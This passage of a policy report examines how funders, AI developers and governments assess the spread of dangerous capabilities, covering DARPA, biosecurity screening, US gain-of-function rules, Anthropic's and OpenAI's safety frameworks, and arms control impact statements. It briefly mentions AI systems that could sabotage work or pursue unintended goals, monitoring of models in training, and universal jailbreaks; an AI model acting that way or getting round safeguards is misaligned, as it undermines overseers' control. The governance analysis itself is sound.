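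The institute suggested that a dedicated forecasting team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or the programme managers could do this work. Programme managers know their projects best, but the institute warned that they might face pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion. It recommended concentrating on short-term forecasts whose outcomes would be known while the forecasters were still in their jobs, so that DARPA could score those forecasts and learn how far to trust the longer-term ones.

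That advice suits AI better than most military technology. DARPA staff usually serve two to four years, which may be too short to see whether a rival copies a new aircraft. But open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in less than a year, so a manager who forecast the spread of an AI capability would probably still be at the agency when the forecast could be checked.

The institute also gave an example of a safeguard that limits harm after a technology has spread. When satellite navigation became commercially available, DARPA limited the speed and altitude at which it would work. This barely affected ordinary users but meant that missile builders could not simply use a commercial receiver.

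#### DARPA's response

DARPA seems to have adopted early, structured discussion but not the probabilities. It appointed Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, as its first visiting scholar on these questions. *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, July 2024) discusses the procedure she created. While staff were still designing a programme, they talked through its implications with an adviser, ideally an outside expert in the subject. They imagined that the programme had succeeded, then considered who might want access, how someone could use the technology against the United States, and what countermeasures would be needed. The adviser recorded the conversation and made recommendations.

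These are good questions about spread, but the conversation also covers many other topics, such as the rules on animal experiments and whether a medical device will need regulatory approval. Crootof describes no numerical forecast that anyone could later check against what happened. The workload is also heavy for a small team. DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024) says the agency starts about 50 programmes a year. Crootof acknowledged that her expertise did not cover everything DARPA does. She said she would have failed if staff came to see the exercise as filling in a worksheet and ticking a box.

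DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) suggests why DARPA may have preferred discussion to numbers. Stefanie Tompkins, then the agency's director, said the unintended consequences of generative AI were still too uncertain to speculate about. She recalled that people who worked on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, foresaw online gaming but not social media.

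There is one report of advice changing a DARPA programme. Before taking the job, Crootof belonged to a group that advised the programme. DARPA had planned it as an experiment in which one track would use the group's advice and another would not. The researchers considered the recommendations good engineering and wanted to adopt them all, so DARPA dropped the comparison. The team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet every technical target, and the programme stayed on schedule.

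This evidence is encouraging but weak. It comes from one of the advisers, and a capable team may be both more willing to take advice and more likely to meet its targets. Without the second track, nobody can tell whether the advice itself helped. Crootof also does not say that any of the changes affected who would obtain the technology.

### Screening first in biology

A funder with hundreds of applications can't assess each one in depth. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* addresses this by having funders judge scientific merit first, then assess risks only for the proposals they are seriously considering. NTI, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, developed the guidance with the International Bio Funders' Compact, a group of funders committed to safe and secure research.

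For laboratory work, the funder then checks three criteria. The proposal needs a detailed assessment if it involves:

- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic;
- changes to a biological agent that could enable it to cause large-scale harm;
- an agent whose ability to spread or cause severe harm is unknown.

If none applies, the funder does only its ordinary safety and ethics checks. Otherwise it asks how large and how likely the harm could be, given the laboratory, its safety staff and its record. It also asks whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the same money could produce a similar public health benefit in another way. The work should go ahead only if the applicant can show that it will be safe, that the remaining risk is as small as possible, that substantial public benefits are likely soon, and that no safer research would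 achieve them.

In the last step, the funder looks for ways to reduce the risk. It checks physical and information security and asks for a plan for handling sensitive results before publication. It can pay for better security or decline the proposal. It also requires a plan to stop work and notify the funder if the research produces an unexpected dangerous result. Matheny mentions mousepox experiments in which changing one gene unexpectedly made the virus resistant to existing vaccines.

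Screening saves effort but misses some dangerous proposals. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and the criteria catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The funder then assesses 65 proposals in detail instead of 1,000, but four dangerous ones get through. The third criterion should reduce such misses because it requires assessment when the risk is unknown. An AI funder would need something similar for training runs that might produce abilities nobody asked for, as happened with Mythos Preview.

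The guidance covers misuse of published knowledge but does not require funders to estimate who would obtain it or when. It also does not cover AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products. NTI says a separate framework for that is forthcoming, and until then funders have to rely on other guidelines for work done entirely on computers. Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety research, supported the guidance. The guidance is voluntary, and individual members of the compact have not necessarily endorsed it.

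### US rules on dangerous biology

The US government has made similar checks a condition of federal funding, so its experience shows what can go wrong when checks are compulsory. Policies from 2012 and 2014 covered dual-use research with particular pathogens. From 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services also reviewed proposals that funding agencies referred to it as likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

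Agencies referred very few projects, and the department had reviewed only three by January 2023, when the US Government Accountability Office published *Public Health Preparedness*. Two were experiments on bird flu, which the department allowed to go ahead. The number may be low because such research is rare, but the office also criticised the test for referral. An agency had to refer a project if it "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, and nobody had defined that phrase. NTI's screening criteria use nearly the same phrase, so two funders could apply them to the same proposal and disagree.

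A broader policy issued in 2024 combined the two kinds of review. In May 2025, just before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research. This research gives a pathogen harmful new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

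That replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), so there are no results yet. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), written by a lawyer, describes the procedure.

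The policy covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. It names seven kinds of dangerous outcome and bars federal funding for research that seeks one, achieves one or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that merely has the potential to produce such an outcome can still get money, but only after extra review:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and states this in writing.
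2. If it might, the researcher and a review body at the university or institute write a first analysis of risks and benefits before applying.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. An independent body serving the whole government decides whether to recommend the project. It can do so only if it confirms that the research is not of the forbidden kind.

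After funding begins, the institution re-examines each reviewed project at least once a year. If the work may have become forbidden research, the researcher has to stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A false written statement could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

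These penalties give researchers a strong reason to answer honestly, but also to avoid harmless work that somebody might later call dangerous. Researchers have to judge for themselves whether a project poses a "substantial risk" and is banned, or only a potential risk and is reviewable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, quotes him and reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

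If that report is right, a general order has stopped far more projects than the earlier reviewers examined in more than five years. But pausing a whole category of projects doesn't show that case-by-case assessment works. The old system depended on funding agencies to refer projects they already wanted to support, and they referred almost none. The new system relies on a broad definition and an independent body, which could receive more cases than it can handle well.

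AI research gets lighter treatment than laboratory work. Research done purely on a computer is generally still eligible for funding, although laboratory work planned with the help of AI has to meet the same tests as any other. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology for dangers. Researchers do not need the group's approval to build a powerful biological AI model.

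### Review as a condition of AI grants

Stanford University has tried a more direct approach with AI research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Ethics and Society Review*. Applicants for certain grants submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The funding programme first chooses proposals on merit. A panel of academics from several disciplines then reads the statements for those proposals and can ask the researchers for changes. The university releases the money only when the review is complete.

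This differs from ordinary research ethics review, which in the United States mostly protects the people who take part in a study. A project that trains a model on public text may have no participants, so nobody would otherwise have to consider what happens when others use the model.

In its first year, the panel considered 41 proposals from a large AI grant programme. In a survey afterwards, all respondents were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The 95% interval for that figure is wide (37% to 77%), consistent with only about 26 respondents. The panel's most common concerns included possible dual use, harm to minorities and unrepresentative data.

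The researchers reported this influence themselves, and because they depend on the university's grants, they may have been reluctant to call the process useless. Still, this is better evidence than IARPA or DARPA has published. The panel appears not to have rejected any project. Its power came from withholding the money until it got satisfactory answers, which is probably enough for small university grants. But a company that has already reserved a data centre for a training run would be under much more pressure to get the panel's agreement quickly.

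#### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into popular products. A funder of safety research may therefore want to know whether a grant will speed up the spread of general capabilities along with safety methods.

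*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire for examining spread. Researchers explain how their project improves safety more than general capabilities, then describe how it might hasten dangerous AI. They also state whether the work would improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether any gain in safety results simply from better capabilities. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that provides free computing power to safety researchers.

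The researcher fills in the questionnaire, so a funder needs some way to check the answers. One possible check draws on *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability across many models, and found that many follow it closely. If an applicant promises to improve a score that rises anyway as models become more capable, the funder has reason to doubt that the project is mainly about safety.

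That check works only when a benchmark exists, and it measures the kind of progress a project makes rather than who will benefit from it. A method that makes models 20% cheaper to train could help dozens of developers even if its inventor calls it safety research. Safety funders mostly make these judgements informally and seldom publish how many applications they reject because of them.

### Who answers, who checks and what changed

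| Procedure | Who answers first | Who checks | Was any project changed or refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA's questions | Programme manager | Senior colleagues, and a red team if someone arranges one | No public record |
| Institute for Progress proposal | A forecasting team, the Tech Council or programme managers | Red teams and security experts | DARPA does not seem to have adopted the forecasts |
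| DARPA's conversations | Programme staff, with an adviser | The adviser, who can only recommend | One earlier programme changed, according to an adviser |
| National Academies framework | Applicant | An agency official, then reviewers for flagged proposals | A recommendation, so no results of its own |
| NTI guidance | Funder, with information from the applicant | Funder, sometimes after consulting outsiders | No published results |
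| US biology review from 2017 | Funding agency | Health department | Three projects reviewed by 2023; two on bird flu went ahead |
| US biology policy of 2026 | Lead researcher, in writing | The institution, then an independent body | Not yet in effect, but 40 projects reportedly remain paused from 2025 |
| Stanford's review | Applicant | A panel of academics | 58% of respondents reported an influence on design; apparently no refusals |
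| AI safety questionnaire | Researcher | Funder, if it uses the answers | Few published figures |

A procedure that leads to few refusals may still be useful, because some researchers may drop a dangerous idea when they know they will have to explain it, and those cases are never counted. But the same could be said of a procedure that had no effect. A funder could get better evidence by keeping the first version of each proposal and comparing it with the version it funded. At Stanford, this comparison would show whether the 58% had changed their plans for releasing a model or only added a paragraph about its risks.

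A funder that wanted to know about spread in particular would also have to ask for forecasts it could check. Only IARPA's questions and the Institute for Progress proposal call for an estimate of how soon a named kind of actor will have the technology, or how likely that actor is to get it within a set time. If IARPA kept its managers' answers from 2015 to 2018, it could now compare some of them with what happened.

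## What do AI companies and regulators require now?

Anthropic and OpenAI both require extensive analysis of what a model can do, and both protect its weights. Neither requires an estimate of when extortion gangs, hospitals or other governments will have the same capability. The earliest review either company requires comes late in training, after the company has spent much of the money. The closest thing to a diffusion assessment is a comparison with competitors, which Anthropic has to write only if it wants to cite their progress as a reason for going ahead. Governments mostly rely on similar documents. UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a clearer call to consider proliferation during development, but it isn't binding.

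### Anthropic's risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models. For each threat, Anthropic explains how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A model that only staff use also needs one if it poses much greater risks than earlier models, either by pursuing goals its developers did not intend or by automating research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that a model poses such risks, so staff may already be using the model by then. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant development decisions as well as releases,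 but the policy does not require the officer to have an analysis before training begins.

Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None concerns hacking, which helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

The weapons thresholds do specify who might misuse a model. One covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other a well-funded team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. For both, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

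That wording covers ordinary access and theft, but not distillation, published methods, staff changing jobs, demonstration or falling training costs. A developer could therefore make the argument successfully even if the same people would get a distilled copy six months later.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped promising to protect models under its lower level of safeguards from distillation attacks, saying that those models were not yet dangerous. It still considered distillation a concern for more capable models. The change is reasonable if the only worry is immediate harm, but a rival can use skills copied from a harmless model to build a stronger one. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a huge scale.

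#### Looking further ahead

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a safety margin so that testing would detect dangers before they arrived. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even with six times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). The company replaced this rule with informal estimates in 2024. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. A diffusion assessment requires forecasting other people's capabilities as well as the developer's own, and Anthropic found it hard to forecast even its own one step ahead.

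Anthropic's current policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safety work. One goal was to start ambitious research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers, which the company had done by April 2026. An early assessment might recommend this kind of preparation. However, the research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company does not treat the goals as hard commitments, though it says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

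Anthropic also plans to prepare others for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. It promises to identify the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon, develop recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. Governments could use this work even if an attacker used another developer's model.

### OpenAI moves some reviews into training

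OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains its two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could create entirely new ways of causing severe harm, and must also have adequate safeguards during development.

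OpenAI first applied the Critical level on 1 September 2026, to a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already suspected that Astra might reach this level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that increased its compute use by about 20%.

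On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed an earlier check, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. This stage normally follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, so the developer already has weights that someone could steal. OpenAI wants the documents to develop into safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It calls this an aspiration and accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

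The procedure has several steps, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes the safety case before starting or continuing reinforcement learning.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

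OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them. They cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. A team could do all three well without considering who would have an equivalent model a year later.

The guidelines also leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI covered deployment in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The first stage includes training, so these reviews come after the decision to fund the model.

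The requirements in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also depend mainly on what a model can do. The company defines critical capability levels for several kinds of danger and reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

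### Security is only part of the answer

All three companies try to prevent theft. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve that access. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. These measures may greatly delay some actors, but nobody can tell by how much without examining the other ways those actors could obtain the same capabilities.

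Commey's model, which adds the rates for separate routes, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service would obtain a capability by theft at a rate of 0.3 per year, by distillation at 0.2 and by its own research at 0.6. The total is 1.1, which gives an average wait of about 11 months. Perfect security would prevent theft, which would reduce the total to 0.8 and lengthen the average wait to 15 months. The four-month delay might be well worth the money, but defenders would still need to plan for the service obtaining the capability.

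One of Anthropic's security decisions did take some account of the routes by which a capability could spread. In May 2025 the company decided that its main security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders or against employees recruited by a foreign state. The biological threat it was considering depended on many people having access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

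The weakness in this argument is that a single thief could post the weights online, which may be enough to give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely, but a proper analysis would have had to estimate both how often thefts occur and what would happen after one.

### When a competitor already has the capability

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure at least some dangers against the tools available in a past year. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons compares a team that has the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

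Using 2021 as a fixed comparison date prevents the spread of a capability from making new models look harmless. If companies compared each model with the latest alternatives, the tenth model that could help a novice make a pathogen would appear to add almost no danger, even though it is as dangerous as the first when compared with what was available in 2021.

The company considers its competitors later, when it decides what to do about the danger. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It then separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

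Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or is probably the cause of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
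- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. The promise about a lead also depends on a forecast of diffusion, since Anthropic has to judge whether anyone else "will soon develop such a model". That promise applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody is close, which may be rare because the leading developers have recently been within a few months of one another.

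Anthropic can still choose to wait, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. It has delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch.

OpenAI's equivalent rule applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is easier to observe. OpenAI then "may adjust" its requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the rule drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

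To keep the promise about overall risk, OpenAI would have to estimate how much difference its safeguards make, given what people can get elsewhere. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. A skilled gang can download it, so OpenAI's filters no longer limit the gang much. A petty criminal who can't run the model still depends on hosted services, so the filters may still stop them. The rival's release is therefore a reason to reconsider each safeguard, but not to assume that all of them are now useless.

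#### How a forecast can make itself true

Under these rules, diffusion is a reason for less caution. A hypothetical example shows why this is understandable but dangerous. Two developers can each build a model that helps attackers. One model would cause $10 billion of expected harm, but two together would cause only $12 billion, because most attackers need only one. Each model would also bring $3 billion of benefits.

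If each developer expects the other to go ahead, each calculates that its own model will add $2 billion of harm and $3 billion of benefits, so both go ahead. Together they cause $12 billion of harm for $6 billion of benefits. If each had expected the other to hold back, neither would have gone ahead, because a single model causes $7 billion more harm than benefit.

Both developers reason correctly from their forecasts, and the forecasts come true because both act on them. If the second developer really would go ahead regardless, the first would make things slightly worse by refusing. An assessor therefore has to ask whether a rival's plans depend on the developer's own decision.

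If a rival distilled a developer's model, or started work because that model had shown what was possible, the developer helped create the competition that it now treats as a reason to continue. Anthropic does not require itself to separate rivals' independent progress from progress that its own models made possible.

#### Anthropic's competitor analysis

Anthropic does put some checks on this kind of argument. It has promised to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own models add little to what others have done. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because the marginal risk is low, its Risk Report must also cover:

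- how its "current and future model capabilities" and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits there are in keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the report.

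This is the closest that either company comes to requiring a diffusion assessment. The reference to future capabilities is especially useful, because it means Anthropic must consider what competitors will have as well as what they have now. But Anthropic only has to analyze competitors. It doesn't have to consider when an extortion gang could download an equivalent model, or whether hospitals would be ready by then. It also has to write the analysis only when it points to competitors to justify itself, although a developer with no close competitor may have the greatest influence over how a capability spreads.

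#### Common standards

Rules that applied to every developer would weaken the excuse that somebody else will go ahead. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems more powerful than an agreed level (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). One reason OpenAI gave for common rules was that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

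A check before building would come earlier than OpenAI's training safety cases. The first of those safety cases would address whether developers could reliably monitor the model, not who else would obtain it. OpenAI has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

The proposed yardstick has problems too. OpenAI wants to combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If developers can't agree on who has reached a limit, each can still claim that another has already passed it.

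### What governments require

Governments have begun to require safety frameworks by law, and companies have responded with separate legal documents. OpenAI (2026) published one on 28 May to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its promises about competitors remain voluntary.

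OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI assesses these risks before deployment and divides capabilities into tiers that describe who would benefit from a model's help. For example, a model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. But the tiers do not include a date by which anyone would have such a model.

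Two other parts of the document could include a forecast of how a capability will spread. OpenAI may use market analyses in its assessments. When it accepts a risk, it also records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". One such condition could be the release of an open-weight model with the same hacking ability. OpenAI does not have to include that condition, but it could do so without a new procedure.

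The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise from development. Developers can choose to show compliance through the code of practice. Under the code, signatories should consider how they will release a model, how easily someone could steal it, how many malicious actors might misuse it, and how capable and motivated those actors are. A thorough analysis of these factors would provide much of the information about recipients needed for a diffusion assessment. But it would cover only one developer's model, whereas a diffusion assessment also covers people who will build or copy an equivalent.

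California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under a 2026 US executive order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. That could give officials another month to prepare for open-weight equivalents, which have recently taken about four to ten months to appear. But the government gets this access only after the developer has paid for and built the model.

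The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse risk. The January 2025 version advises developers to identify who might misuse a planned model and to estimate its dangerous capabilities before building it. It also advises them to consider whether they can protect the model from theft. Assessing these risks before development is the right order for a funder too.

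#### Autonomous weapons

States in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, "the risk of proliferation should be considered" when developing or acquiring new weapons based on this technology, along with physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons.

The principle applies during development and treats proliferation as separate from security, which most of the AI documents do not. A defence ministry that had fully secured its own drones would still have to consider whether other countries would copy the design. But the principle isn't legally binding. It also doesn't specify who should consider the risk, whether they should write anything down, or what they should do if the risk is high, so a ministry could claim to have followed it after one conversation.

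### Warning defenders after a discovery

Another proposal would help governments prepare once a developer or researcher finds a dangerous capability. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, base it loosely on the way security researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. It has three roles:

- Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a capability.
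- A coordinator in the US government receives the reports and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders, including government agencies and companies, work on a response before the public learns about the capability.

In one example, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks. The developer and the government then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In another, an improvement to a free biological design tool makes it much better at designing pathogens, and governments track progress while they develop countermeasures.

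The proposal would give defenders more time, though perhaps not much. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview six weeks before announcing it. If it had reported the model's abilities to a coordinator on the first day, defenders elsewhere would have gained at most six weeks. An assessment made before training could have given them months, but they would have been much less certain what to prepare for.

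Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for not reporting might report so much that they overwhelm the coordinator, while those that doubt the law protects them might report too little. The proposal focuses first on the most advanced models, but its designers expect that less advanced ones will eventually gain the same capabilities and that the coordinator may then need more finders.

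A coordinator would also be useful to funders. If a diffusion assessment predicted that extortion gangs would have a new hacking agent within a year, the coordinator could warn defenders before the developer had finished building it. But the proposed process starts with evidence that the capability already exists.

### Who has to assess what, and when

| Document | Who assesses | When | What they examine | Legal force |
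|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Every three to six months, and after some new models | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk; competitors if Anthropic relies on marginal risk | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Before deployment; Critical models also need safeguards during development | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Voluntary |
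| OpenAI's training safety cases | Training team, with a dissenting report and senior review | Before starting or continuing reinforcement learning | Behaviour, containment and monitoring | Voluntary, and still developing |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Before deployment | Severe risks, safeguards and security | Written to meet legal duties |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Before release, and before some internal use | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Voluntary |
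| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | During development and before release | Systemic risks; under the code, also theft and possible misusers | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary |
| California's Act | Developer | Framework in advance; report at release | Catastrophic risks, safeguards and security | Binding |
| US executive order of 2026 | US government | Up to 30 days before release | The finished model | Applies to participating developers |
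| NIST's draft guidance | Developer | Before building the model, then throughout | Likely misusers, expected capabilities and theft | Voluntary |
| UN guiding principle | Not specified | When developing or acquiring a weapon | Proliferation, terrorist acquisition and security | Not binding |
| Coordinated disclosure | Finders, then a coordinator and defenders | After someone discovers the capability | Evidence of the capability and possible responses | A proposal |

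## What happened when a law required such assessments of weapons programmes?

From November 1975 to April 1994, US law required officials to send Congress an Arms Control Impact Statement with every funding request for a major weapons programme. Officials were supposed to analyse how the programme would affect arms control policy and negotiations, but they left out many programmes, wrote very little about the others, and seem hardly ever to have changed a programme because of a statement.

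Officials might discuss whether a missile would encourage an arms race, but they did not have to estimate when the Soviet Union or anyone else would have one like it, so the statements were not quite diffusion assessments. Still, like a cautious funder of AI, Congress wanted the people developing a dangerous technology to consider its wider effects before anyone committed the money.

### How Congress came to require the statements

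In 1974 a House subcommittee reviewed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which advised the president, because members felt it had lost influence. The following January, six congressmen introduced a bill to strengthen it. Any department that wanted an expensive weapons programme would first have to describe the alternatives to the programme and its effects on arms control. ACDA would then write its own review, and Congress would receive both.

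Hoffmann (1975), the Defense Department's general counsel, objected that the statements would be slow and costly. He also warned that private citizens could use them to challenge sensitive defence policies in court, as they already did under environmental laws. In a memo filed with Hoffmann's letter, Les Janka of the National Security Council (NSC) staff raised further objections, including that the law would make ACDA an adversary of the departments it had to work with, so they would give it only the information the law specified.

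Congress passed a weaker version in November 1975. Departments did not have to discuss alternatives, and Congress would see ACDA's own opinion only if a committee asked for it. No court could enforce any of the requirements. A programme needed a statement if it met any of three conditions:

- It involved nuclear weapons, or vehicles or facilities intended mainly to deliver them, at any cost.
- It involved other weapons or military facilities and would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year.
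- It involved other "weapons systems or technology" that the NSC, on ACDA's advice, found to have a significant effect on arms control.

### The first three rounds

| Budget year | Sent to Congress | What officials covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | August 1976 | 16 programmes, out of at least 70 that ACDA thought qualified |
| 1978 | January 1977 | 26 programmes, plus a list of 76 others described as having no obvious impact |
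| 1979 | March 1978 | About half of 300 qualifying budget items |

In *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, Staats (1977) judged the first two rounds of statements unsatisfactory. He headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Most of the first statements were no longer than a paragraph and focused on the weapon's advantages. They arrived after Congress had authorised the defence budget and just before its final vote on funding.

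Officials had some excuse for the first round of statements, because the law was new and a few members of Congress had agreed that officials should write a small number well. The second round came much earlier in the budget process, but the statements were still only a few paragraphs long.

The list of 76 programmes saved officials from writing pointless statements about a fleet tug and replacement ammunition. But it also included a nuclear-era missile for bombers, meant to destroy military and "urban-industrial targets", and research on the reentry systems of ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress, thought roughly half of the 76 should have had statements. Its analysts also wrote model statements for selected weapons, which fill 136 pages of the study that Gellner summarised for Congress. The analysts clearly found more to discuss than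 the officials had, although length doesn't prove quality.

For the third round, the NSC asked ACDA to write the first drafts. ACDA's *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977) describes a more ambitious plan for 32 papers on about 72 programmes, with the sponsoring departments supplying only descriptions and costs. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found that many items were still missing. ACDA had decided that some did not matter. It had overlooked others, partly because it worked from the previous year's budget and the Department of Energy had not given it a complete new one. Auditors could not always tell which budget items a statement covered.

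### Cost was a poor guide to danger

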